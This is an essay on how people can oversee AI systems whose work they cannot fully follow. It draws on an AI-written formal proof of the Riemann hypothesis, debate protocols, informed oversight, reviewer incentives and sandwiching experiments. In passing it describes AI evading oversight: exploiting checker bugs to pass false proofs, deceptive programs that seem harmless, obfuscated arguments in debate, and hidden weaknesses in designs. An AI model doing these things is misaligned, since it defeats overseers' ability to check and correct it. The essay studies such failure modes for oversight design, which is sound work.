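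Checking the formal statements of other theorems takes far more reading. In November, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that were not in Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all those definitions carefully. He thought the best evidence that they were right was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem, since the classification would probably be false if one of the groups were defined incorrectly.

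People can also assume that a formal proof covers more than it does. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counted around 38 whose code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that the code did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with a Lean proof" could easily be misled. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that when an AI translates a written proof into Lean, the check establishes that the translation is correct, but the written proof may still contain a mistake. Alpöge's release avoided this problem because it had no written proof.

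The remaining risk is that the checker itself is wrong. In July 2026, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed both Lean's kernel and an outdated version of the main independent checker, because each had a different bug. Lean's creator describes the episode in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). His team had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the bug.

AI had become good at finding such bugs, and some people feared that it might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Joachim Breitner, who develops Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he has not seen an AI try this without being asked. But he thought the lasting solution was a checker that had itself been proved correct. Claude wrote one, called con-leche, under his supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that con-leche's correctness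 proof assumes that a standard form of set theory contains no contradiction, and that it doesn't cover bugs in the software that turns con-leche into a running program.

People used con-leche, a checker written by Claude, on a proof written with Claude. The check did not depend only on Claude's work, because Lean's official kernel had checked con-leche's own proof, and other checkers also accepted the Riemann proof. For a false proof to pass, several programs would have to fail on the same argument. The July bugs show that this can happen with two checkers, but it becomes less likely with each added checker.

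### A refutation that people could soon follow

A month earlier, people had understood another major AI result much faster. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which says that for some constant *c* greater than zero, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. Researchers used it to argue that many other problems were hard too.

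In late October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written paper that refuted the hypothesis, with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker result. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from less important factors, the new method takes

2^(*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*))

steps, where *O* allows for a constant multiple. Dividing the exponent by *n* leaves log log *n* / √log *n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. For large enough *n*, the exponent is therefore smaller than *cn*, whatever positive value *c* has. The fall is slow. With logarithms to base 2, the ratio is about 0.66 when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰ and 0.13 when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the result matters mainly for theory.

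Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof, giving up the best possible bound to make the idea clearer. Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's version to anyone who wanted to understand the argument. Less than a month after the announcement, Siggy, a blogger with a doctorate in physics, outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026).

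The Riemann proof has been harder to understand, partly because of how Alpöge released it. OpenAI's result came with a paper, and readers could work through its central method on a small example. Readers of the Riemann proof had to start from code, and only one of its 175,000 files contained any comments. In August, Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's less obvious zeros lie on the line, and Anthropic had two mathematicians study Claude's paper and write a concise note for experts.

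The code has since become much shorter. Volunteers found that the final argument made up only 6.6% of the original, while the rest built groundwork that Mathlib lacked. Deleting unused code automatically would have saved only about 8%. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a complete rewrite in two editions, one of about 300,000 lines meant for reading and one of about 76,000 lines meant to be as short as possible. The short edition passed six checkers. The final argument took up more than a million lines of the original, so the rewrite must have shortened the argument itself at least fifteenfold.

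### Does an unreadable proof count?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think that a proof must be intelligible. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they say that proofs have historically contained ideas that mathematicians could grasp and pass on. A proof also gives a person reasons to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle the person can go through it alone. Someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted 17 million lines has to rely on the checkers.

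But mathematicians have long relied on results they hadn't fully followed. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow says he gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result in his own field, and trusted its authors and readers. He may have had weaker grounds for believing the theorem than anyone now has for believing the Riemann hypothesis. De Toffoli and Duede's argument is more convincing as an account of what mathematicians want from a proof than as a reason to doubt this one.

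Klowden and Tao had predicted in March that the ability to prove theorems would increasingly be separated from the reasoning needed to discover and understand them. They also described how experts judge an argument's "smell" before checking its steps. An argument smells good if it gives insight, for instance by showing which part is difficult and which parts are routine. They expected that AI trained only for formal correctness would write "odorless" proofs, which are valid but teach readers less than they hoped to learn.

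Losing the sense of "smell", the feeling that something in a proof is off, also makes errors harder to catch, because a bad smell is often the first sign of a mistake. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, observes that polished writing can make a gap harder to notice, and that AI can surround a single mistake with a lot of sensible mathematics. A formal check can catch errors in the proof without relying on smell, but people still need it to notice that a definition is odd.

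David Bessis, a mathematician who left the field to found a machine-learning company, thinks proving theorems was never the hardest part of the work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) contrasts "official math", which derives theorems from axioms, with "secret math", the intuition that leads people to good definitions. He says his second-best theorem was easy to prove, but it was difficult to sense that something like it should be true and to find the concepts that made it easy to state. If he is right, AI could prove many famous theorems while people remained better at secret math. His essay dates from April, however, and a proof that people had failed to find since 1859 may well have needed new concepts. This will be easier to judge once mathematicians have studied the rewritten version.

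Idrissi's position is between these views. He thinks knowing that a statement is true is valuable, sometimes enormously so, even if the proof is long and ugly. But if an AI answered a question that had bothered him for years and he still couldn't see why the answer was true, he would consider the work unfinished.

Stan Letovsky, who wrote a doctoral thesis in the 1980s on how people understand programs, regards the complaints as another case of moving the goalposts. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026), he suggests that a proof becomes easier to understand as it gets shorter relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. An unreadable proof may therefore have a readable equivalent that nobody has found yet. The two editions of the Riemann proof support him only in part. Both are far shorter than the original, but the one designed for reading is four times as long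 as the other because people also need explanations and signposts.

### What the proof shows about Claude's understanding

When nobody can follow a formal proof, the length of its code is poor evidence that it came from deeper insight than people have. Anthropic had Claude write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem earlier in 2026, and it ran to 13 million lines, although mathematicians have understood a proof of that theorem since the 1990s. Some of the Riemann proof's length was a joke, but formal proofs are generally long because they spell out what experts take for granted and often have to build theories that the library lacks.

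We also can't conclude the opposite, that Claude succeeded by brute search. Suppose a proof takes a thousand decisions, each with ten reasonable options. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to make them all, far too many to try. A checker helps a great deal if the proof can be divided into a thousand intermediate results, because the system can then settle them one at a time, in at most ten thousand tries. But the checker can only confirm that an intermediate result is true, not that it leads towards the theorem, so something still has to choose the right results to prove. Pagel describes AI systems proposing a strategy, dividing it into smaller claims, working on many at once and abandoning dead ends, while a mathematician frames the question and guides the work. Alpöge's choices may therefore account for part of the success.

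Choosing useful intermediate results takes some understanding of how the parts of a problem fit together. The finished proof isn't enough to judge how much was needed here, because it doesn't show, for example, how many strategies failed first or who suggested the one that worked.

Hills's account of understanding suggests that a better test is whether Claude can explain the proof and use its ideas on related problems. The early results are mixed. Two days after the release, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide that he had written with Claude and two other AI systems. The draft reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but proves none of them outright. The systems may have been unable to explain the difficult part, or two days may have been too short. The rewrite is more impressive, because it is hard to reorganise an argument, cut it by more than 99% and add a guide for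 readers without understanding what each part is for, though Sernau and his colleagues may have supplied much of that understanding.

People can also check a proof without understanding it, as Fortnow did in 1985. His supervisor, Michael Sipser, gave him a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, and Fortnow spent many hours on it, until he felt he had verified every step. When he began to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind them, and Fortnow had none. He says he really understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague had written a different proof.

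### Is anything beyond human understanding in principle?

An AI might one day produce a proof or a plan that people could never understand, however long they studied it. The physicist David Deutsch thinks this is impossible. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. The argument runs roughly as follows:

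1. A general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
2. A human brain can do this too, and people can extend its speed and memory with writing, machines and perhaps one day implants.
3. Another mind could therefore have an advantage over people only in speed and memory, which people can make up for.
4. To say that some part of the world would remain beyond them is to say that it has no explanation, which is like appealing to the supernatural.

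The weak step in Deutsch's argument is from carrying out a computation to understanding it. The man in Searle's Chinese room carries out every step of a program and understands none of the conversation. Deutsch can reply that understanding is itself a kind of computation, so a brain with enough help could carry it out too. But if the computation needs a million times a brain's memory, nearly all of it would take place in the added machinery. People could then dispute, as they do about the Chinese room, whether the person understands or only the combined system does.

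The philosopher Colin McGinn argues that some questions are beyond human understanding. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys can understand things that rats can't, and people can understand things that monkeys can't, so it would be surprising if human minds had no limits. McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. People are acquainted with consciousness only through introspection and with the brain only through observation, so he thinks neither can supply the concept that links them. He thinks the link is perfectly natural and that a different kind of mind might grasp it easily.

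Deutsch would deny that people are just the next step after monkeys. Computers became universal once they passed a certain threshold, and he thinks human minds passed a similar one when they began to create explanations. Dennett objected that a monkey doesn't understand the questions it can't answer, whereas people understand the question about consciousness well enough to argue over it. Neither reply is decisive, because a threshold for computing need not be a threshold for forming every concept, and people might understand a question without having the concepts needed to answer it.

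The Riemann proof doesn't appear to be closed to people in McGinn's sense. People understand the question, they designed the rules of inference, and every definition in the code is built from simpler ones they already have. Someone might still fail to see why a particular definition is useful, but that would be due to a lack of effort or teaching at least as much as to missing concepts.

It is easier to show that some theorems have no short proof. Suppose we could calculate, from the length of any statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof, if it has one. A program could then decide whether the statement was provable by checking every possible proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every statement of arithmetic, so we can't calculate such a maximum. Under any fixed set of axioms for arithmetic, some short theorems must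 therefore have only proofs too long for anyone to read. New axioms can shorten some of these proofs dramatically, and Deutsch would expect people to look for them, but other theorems will always have proofs that are still too long.

Even proofs of ordinary length can take up much of a career. This is how long the Riemann proof would take to read at ten seconds a line, for 40 hours a week and 50 weeks a year:

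| Version | Length | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 17 million lines | 24 years |
| Edition meant for reading | 300,000 lines | 21 weeks |
| Shortest edition | 76,000 lines | 5 weeks |

Ten seconds is far too little to understand a difficult line, and at a minute a line, the original would take more than 140 years to read. A team could divide it up, as mathematicians did with the classification of finite simple groups, but then no single member would have followed the whole argument. The table also shows that the reading time can fall quickly, from a whole career on 20 November to a few months five days later, so a result that is too long to read today may become readable later.

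For an overseer, how long it takes to understand an AI's work matters more than whether people could ever understand it. Deutsch may be right that people could eventually understand anything an AI does, but an overseer who has to approve a plan by Friday can't wait for a simpler version. If an AI produces results faster than people can simplify them, the backlog will grow, even if people could understand each result given enough time.

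### Checking without understanding

To oversee the Riemann proof, people needed a statement short enough to read, a set of permitted axioms, and checkers that didn't depend on Claude's honesty. They didn't need to understand more than Claude, or even to follow its argument. This supports the view that people can oversee an AI without understanding more than it does, but not the four-step argument, which relies on people understanding more.

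The one task that still required someone who understood number theory was checking that the formal statement meant what Riemann meant. That took far less understanding than the proof would have, because it is much easier to explain what the Riemann hypothesis claims than why it is true. Overseers have this advantage whenever they can define success more easily than they can achieve it.

Three of the OpenAI papers, none of which came with Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error. A formal check of the full argument would have caught this routine slip. Without one, it remained until somebody read the papers closely enough to find it.

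The method works for mathematics because people can state theorems exactly, and it should also work for software whose required behaviour they can state exactly. Nobody has yet written a short, exact definition of a safe research plan or a good medical decision.

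## When an understanding gap would give overseers an advantage

Without an exact definition of a safe plan or a good decision, somebody has to recognise the bad ones. According to step 3 of the argument, whoever understands more can do this, because they catch errors that the other misses. But even if people understand more than an AI that outperforms them, they can catch its errors only if the errors occur where people can see them, and if people know when to trust their own judgment over the AI's and have time to look.

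Suppose a doctor gets 20 of 100 cases wrong and an AI gets 10 wrong. If the AI's 10 errors are all among the doctor's 20, the doctor can't correct any of them. If they have no errors in common, the doctor is right on every case the AI gets wrong, despite making more errors overall. Deeper understanding is one reason errors might differ this way, but extra information can have the same effect. A patient's daughter who knows about a penicillin allergy can catch a dangerous prescription without understanding pharmacology.

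Even a doctor who is right in every case the AI gets wrong can improve on the AI only by overruling more of its wrong answers than its right ones. If the doctor and the AI have no errors in common, they disagree about 30 cases, and the AI is right in 20 of them. A doctor who always overrules the AI therefore makes 20 errors instead of 10.

Gaube and colleagues call this appropriate reliance and treat it as part of the most demanding kind of oversight, in which people and AI together do better than either alone. Detecting bad output and deciding whether to override it is less demanding, and taking over when the AI fails is less demanding still. The four-step argument works only if people can at least detect errors.

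### A reviewer who makes a good AI worse

Suppose a reviewer flags 60% of an AI's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, and replaces every flagged answer. The replacement is always correct when the AI was wrong, and always wrong when the AI was right. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the share of correct answers after the review is

0.95*a* + 0.6(1 − *a*).

With an AI that is right 80% of the time, accuracy rises to 88%. With one that is right 98% of the time, it falls to 94.3%, because the same reviewer now has fewer errors to catch and more right answers to wrongly flag. Review breaks even when the AI's accuracy, *a*, is about 92.3%, where 0.05*a* = 0.6(1 − *a*). To improve on the 98% AI, a reviewer who still caught 60% of errors would have to flag fewer than about 1.2% of the right answers.

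The flags are still useful if they lead to a careful check, such as a laboratory test or a second opinion, rather than an immediate replacement. The table's last column assumes the check always finds the right answer.

| AI's accuracy | Answers flagged | Flagged answers that are wrong | Accuracy if the reviewer replaces them all | Accuracy if a careful check decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16% | 75% | 88% | 92% |
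| 92.3% | 9.2% | 50% | 92.3% | 96.9% |
| 98% | 6.1% | 20% | 94.3% | 99.2% |

With the best of these AIs, people check 6.1% of the answers and find 60% of the errors, about ten times as many as they would find by checking the same number at random. If they correct every wrong answer they check, they can spoil almost a quarter of the right ones they check without lowering overall accuracy.

So a reviewer whose corrections would do harm can still have an advantage in oversight, if someone has time to check the answers it flags. If an AI gave a million answers a day, the reviewer would flag 61,000 of them. At ten minutes each, the checks would occupy about 1,270 people working eight-hour days. The reviewer also misses 40% of the errors, and these won't be checked because they aren't flagged. That share will probably grow if developers train the AI on the reviewer's approval, for the reason Bowkis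 and colleagues gave.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Many people who work on oversight expect overseers to have an advantage even if they understand less than the AI, because checking work is usually easier than doing it. One example is 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true-or-false values that meet every condition in a long list. Finding values that work can take a very long time, but anyone can check a proposed solution by going through the list once. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check NP, and the class of problems that are quick to solve P. Most believe that some problems in NP are not in P, though nobody has proved it.

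In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the safety researcher Jan Leike applies the idea to software. People are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large program. But if a second AI points to a possible bug, checking whether it is real is much easier for a person than finding it would have been.

The comparison with NP doesn't extend to all tasks, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. For some other tasks, producing an answer is easier than checking it. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. An overseer can sensibly respond by sending back any program that doesn't obviously stop and asking for a simpler one. The same policy would work for many other tasks, but overseers would have to give up whatever an AI can do only in ways that people can't check. The policy is less reliable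 against a deceptive AI, which could write a program that seems obviously harmless but isn't.

Leike's example also depends on someone pointing out the bug. A person can confirm that a particular bug exists by running the program and seeing it fail, but no single observation confirms that no bugs remain. Suppose a program has ten serious bugs and the second AI has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently. The chance that it finds them all is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A person who checked every report and found it accurate could easily conclude that the program was now safe.

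John Wentworth, another safety researcher, thinks undetected flaws are everywhere. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he looks at his keyboard, his refrigerator and other things around his house, and expects most of them to have flaws he didn't notice when he bought them. This counts against the claim that checking is *easy*, though not against the weaker claim that checking is *easier* than producing, since building a good refrigerator would still be harder than finding out what is wrong with his. An overseer needs the stronger claim, because even if finding the flaw in an AI's plan is easier than writing the plan, the overseer may be unable to do either.

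Checking is hardest where no agreed standard exists. If two experts disagree about whether a research plan is safe, they can't safely settle it by running the plan. An expert who understands the subject better than the AI may be right to object, but has no quick way to prove it.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to extend what people can check. Two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person decides who won. In Go, for example, suppose one AI says White is winning and the other says Black is. A judge who knows only the rules couldn't tell from the board which is right. But the AIs can play the game out, each choosing its best moves, and the judge then only has to count the score. If both play perfectly, the one that was right can always win.

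"AI safety via debate" compares the judge to a program that can do only quick calculations. Alone, the program can solve the problems in P. If it is given solutions to check, it can also solve those in NP. If it judges a debate between perfect debaters that can run for many rounds, it can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

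The judge may not even have to read much of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, describe a form of cross-examination:

1. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a calculation.
2. The other, Bob, accepts it or points to a single step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, by looking at its result and the two values that went into it.

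If the calculation has *s* steps and each is a simple logical operation on two bits (yes-or-no values), the judge has to read at most log₂*s* + 3 bits. Bob's choice of step takes log₂*s* bits, and the step's result and two inputs take one bit each. For a calculation of a million steps, the total is about 23 bits. The judge can therefore settle a question without being able to do the calculation or having time to read it.

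This assumes that Bob can find the mistake. Sometimes he can't, a problem researchers call *obfuscated arguments*. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) explains that a dishonest debater can build an argument so long and complicated that the honest one has no short rebuttal. Bob may be sure that the conclusion is false, and therefore that one of a thousand steps is wrong, without knowing which one. If he guesses, the judge will almost certainly find nothing wrong with the step he picks.

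*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) reviews the attempts to solve this. The earlier methods fail in the realistic case, where the two AIs are equally powerful but have limited computing power. A method from 2024 works for such debaters, but on a narrower class of problems. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) covers a broader class, problems that can be split repeatedly into smaller ones. Nobody has shown that an argument about whether a research plan is safe can always be split this way. Debate experiments have had some encouraging results, mostly with AI judges.

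Debate reduces what a person has to understand to a single step, so people don't need to understand more than the AI. But the debaters must understand the subject well enough to find each other's mistakes. If two copies of KataGo debated whether a ring of stones was safe, both would say yes, and the human judge would have to notice the danger without their help.

### Knowing what the AI knows

Christiano sets a stricter standard, under which an overseer is safe only if it knows everything the AI knows that is relevant to whether a proposed action is good. For example, an AI might design a computer with a hidden weakness that would let an attacker take it over. An engineer who understands computers better than the AI does may still approve the design because they don't know about the weakness.

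Arbital's *Informed oversight* points out that overseeing another system can therefore be difficult even for a smarter overseer. When an overseer rewards a weaker system based on an estimate of how good its work is, the reward encourages good work only if the weaker system can't tell where the estimate is wrong. For example, a teacher who paints far better than a student may still not realise that the student copied a prize-winning picture from a little-known original. Step 3 fails here, although the teacher understands more about painting.

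In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to make the standard precise. He is generous about what counts as an AI's belief, and includes anything that someone could reasonably infer from how it works. If we assume that a chess program is trying to win, for example, we can infer from its moves that it believes a certain line of play is good for Black. Let 𝔼¹ stand for the overseer's expectations, 𝔼² for the AI's, and 𝔼 for those of whoever is deciding whether to trust the arrangement. The overseer *dominates* the AI if, for every bounded quantity *X*,

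𝔼[*X* | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[*X*] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)],

where Φ is any reasonably simple fact about the two sets of expectations. For instance, suppose the overseer puts the chance that a design will leak data at 2%, while the AI's behaviour implies a chance of 30%. If the overseer dominates the AI, someone who learns both figures will still believe the 2%, because the overseer has already taken into account whatever lies behind the 30%.

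An AI can have beliefs in this sense even if it can't explain anything and so lacks understanding on Hills's account. So an overseer who understands more than the AI may still fail Christiano's test. Shallow understanding can make the test easier or harder to pass, depending on the kind of shallowness. A straight line fitted to a few hundred house prices contains little that a careful analyst with the same data couldn't work out. But an AI with shallow understanding could instead contain millions of partial rules that predict well for reasons nobody can state.

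Christiano considers this second kind of system the hard case. If an AI deduces its answers from a few principles, an overseer can test the principles against data and then follow the deductions. There may be no argument to follow if the AI found a rule by trial and error, but the overseer can't dismiss the rule, because its record of success is good evidence. Christiano is "tentatively optimistic" about AI systems that design new ones by reasoning that an overseer could follow, and much more worried about opaque computations that "just work". If he is right, an AI that understood its subject deeply could be easier to oversee than one that performed equally well without that understanding, the reverse of what the four-step argument suggests.

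When overseers can't find out what an AI knows, they face an awkward choice. Christiano's example is an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator, based on physics that nobody can follow. People can refuse, and give up everything AI could do for them using knowledge they can't follow. Or they can approve the design because earlier ones seemed to work, without knowing whether they really did. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, hopes to ease this choice with a tool that would determine whether an AI's output looks good "for the right reasons".

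The test is hardest to pass if the AI understands more than its overseers. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, compares such an AI with a central bank. Legislatures can delegate power to a bank because they can monitor it, judge its results and take the power back. An AI far more capable than people might understand them much better than they understood it. People could try to judge it only by its results, but they would still need an independent way to tell whether the results were good. Rost adds that safeguards which normally work separately, such as holding an institution to account and limiting its powers, would weaken together because they all depend on the same ability to oversee.

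### How a gap can make errors harder to find

People are fairly good at guessing where a colleague will go wrong, because people mostly find the same things difficult. They seem to judge AI the same way. In laboratory experiments, *Human Learning about AI* (2024) found that people assume tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. They infer a lot about an AI's ability from a failure on a task that people find easy, or a success on one that people find hard.

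It is reasonable to infer that a person who can prove a difficult theorem can also read a calendar. With a "strange" intelligence, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel call it, the inference can fail in either direction. Suppose an overseer has time to check a tenth of an AI's work and picks the tenth that looks hardest. If the work were a junior colleague's, this check might find half the errors. If the AI's errors have nothing to do with what people find hard, the check will find about a tenth of them, no more than a random check would. The file name that gave away a test for scheming was an error of this kind.

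*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) also suggests that AI errors may be more correlated than people's. Copies of one AI may all make the same mistake, and that could do far more damage than people's varied mistakes before anyone noticed. But someone who found one instance would know what to look for in the rest, so overseers who study results in bulk might catch errors that reviewers of single answers miss.

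Explanations can make oversight harder if the AI doesn't understand its own reasoning. Claude 3.5, for example, adds numbers partly by estimating the answer. If someone asked such a model how it adds, it might well describe carrying the one, because that is how people explain addition in the text it learned from. That is a valid way to add, but it isn't how the model does it. An overseer who believed the explanation would test sums with many carries and might never test the estimates, where the real weakness could be.

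An explanation helps an overseer only if wrong answers tend to come with worse explanations than right ones. A model that can state a principle without being able to apply it, like those that Mancoridis and colleagues tested, can give a good explanation even when its answer is wrong. An overseer who checks the answer less carefully after reading such an explanation will miss more errors than one who sees only the answer.

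### The cost of paying attention

A reviewer who could find the errors still has to keep looking for them, and the effort gets harder to justify as errors become rare. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this problem the human–AI contracting paradox. They conclude that an organisation may rationally limit its use of advanced AI, rely on AI entirely and accept some failures, or even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people alert.

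For example, suppose that checking an answer takes effort that a reviewer values at £1 and always reveals any error, but the reviewer can also submit the AI's answer unread. If the employer pays a fixed amount for each correct answer, checking raises the reviewer's chance of being paid only by the AI's error rate. To make checking worthwhile, the payment has to be at least £5 if 20% of answers contain errors, £50 if 2% do, and £1,000 if 0.1% do.

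Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that this is a general problem. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers, it must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate, even if the employer pays only for correct answers in a random sample. More elaborate schemes, such as a bonus for reaching a set overall accuracy, may need less, but the cost still rises without limit as *p* approaches zero.

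Their solution is to plant errors. If the employer secretly puts a wrong answer into 5% of the tasks and pays £20 for each one that the reviewer corrects, the reviewer earns an average of £1 per task checked, however rare the AI's own errors are, and the employer pays only that much. But reviewers mustn't be able to tell planted errors from real ones, and an AI's errors are hard to imitate if they follow no human pattern. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes, which solves this problem only for the kinds of mistake that somebody has already noticed.

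Pay is only part of the difficulty. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that workers who misjudge how good an AI is also put their effort in the wrong places, so a better AI doesn't always mean better results from the two together. Overseers may also lose the understanding that was supposed to give them an edge. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this by assuming that people gain skill from cases that the AI gets wrong and lose it when they leave the work to the AI. To keep their skill constant, people have to work through at least this share of cases themselves:

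*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*),

where *π* is the AI's failure rate, *φ* the speed of learning and *γ* the speed of forgetting. If learning is ten times as fast as forgetting, the share is 50% when the AI fails in one case out of ten, and 91% when it fails in one out of a hundred. The paper concludes that radiologists would have to read more than nine scans in ten without decisive help from AI.

That figure depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. The paper also finds that if checking a correct answer teaches something, the required share still rises as AI improves, unless a correct answer teaches as much as a failure. But the rise can be very small. If a correct answer teaches half as much, the same equations give 15% when the AI fails in one case out of ten and 17% when it fails in one out of a hundred. Radiologists surely learn something from scans that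 the AI reads correctly, so the share needed to keep their skills may be quite modest.

Reviewers' attention also costs much less when they know where the errors will be. Wharton advises organisations to prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose an AI is right 98% of the time, and all its errors fall in one recognisable tenth of its cases, where it is right 80% of the time. The reviewer who flags 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones can ignore the other nine tenths. Replacing every flagged answer in the weak tenth raises overall accuracy to 98.8%, whereas doing so everywhere would lower it to about 94.3%. The payment needed to make a check worthwhile falls from £50 to £5.

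An understanding gap could make an AI predictable in this way if people knew which tasks the gap affected. They might know, for example, that the AI handles familiar cases well but goes wrong when a rule changes. But developers would know this too and would try to train the weakness away, which would fail only if the gap was principled.

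## Experiments with human and AI overseers

People who know where an AI tends to go wrong can focus on those cases. But in most oversight experiments, participants know only that the AI is usually right and sometimes wrong, and they have to work out which answers to trust.

These experiments are awkward to design because somebody must know the right answers to score the overseers, but the overseers must not know them. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called *sandwiching*. The experimenters choose a task at which an AI is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the AI without consulting the experts, and the experts grade the result.

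### A chatbot that helped people beat it

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested a simplified version of this. Their chatbot had 52 billion weights and was far weaker than today's models. One task consisted of exam questions, many on specialised subjects. In the other, people had five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story, too little time to read it. They could question the chatbot about the story however they liked.

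| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best score alone. On the exam questions, they said they learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some described asking about each possible answer in a fresh conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. On the reading task, they said they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the story.

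The results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues had removed a fifth person from each group for scoring too high without the model (84% and 89%), since sandwiching requires people who need the model's help. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, so participants could find out which of their methods worked, but nobody could give the overseers of a superhuman system the correct answers. The model also made people overconfident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, more than their accuracy justified.

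Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggest a simpler explanation for part of the gain, which is that people often answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. On the exam questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with the wrong one. A second set of data showed the same pattern. If cross-examining the model had produced the gain, we might expect people to have sent more messages when they ended up with the right answer.

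A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. Each question had four possible answers, so someone who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 57%, as the participants did alone. If that person copied the model on the other questions, and the model got 57% of those right, the score would be

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75,

which is what people using the model actually scored. The match is closer than the assumptions deserve, because people half-know many answers and the model may do worse on questions that people find hard. But it shows that people could have beaten the model without catching a single mistake in its reasoning. They only had to know some things that it didn't, and that advantage shrinks as models learn more.

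The message counts are weak evidence by themselves, since people probably send more messages when a question is harder. They also don't explain the results of the reading task, where the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy. In that task, people could check what the model told them against the story, though they didn't have time to read all of it.

### When people had little knowledge to add

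Recchia and colleagues next tried questions that people would know little about. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Every question had two possible answers. The researchers had already tested GPT-3.5 on the questions, and they chose each person's set so that the model had got exactly three of the four right. Participants made a guess, talked to the model, and then answered again. The instructions taught them the methods that Bowman and colleagues' participants had recommended.

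Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards. If they had copied the model's original answers, they would have been right 75% of the time.

People lost those four points by rejecting more of the model's right answers than its wrong ones, even though they were more likely to reject any given answer if it was wrong. In the published figures, the model was originally wrong in 192 cases, one per person, and people got the right answer in 72 of them. To end up with 71% overall, they must have given the wrong answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where the model had been right.

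Even the 72 successes overstate how well people caught errors. In 20 of them, the model switched to arguing for the correct answer. In another 12, people succeeded for reasons such as selecting an answer by mistake, or without learning anything useful from the model. That leaves 40 cases, about a fifth of the model's errors, in which people noticed a contradiction or worked out the answer from its responses. A model that was consistently wrong would have given them fewer clues.

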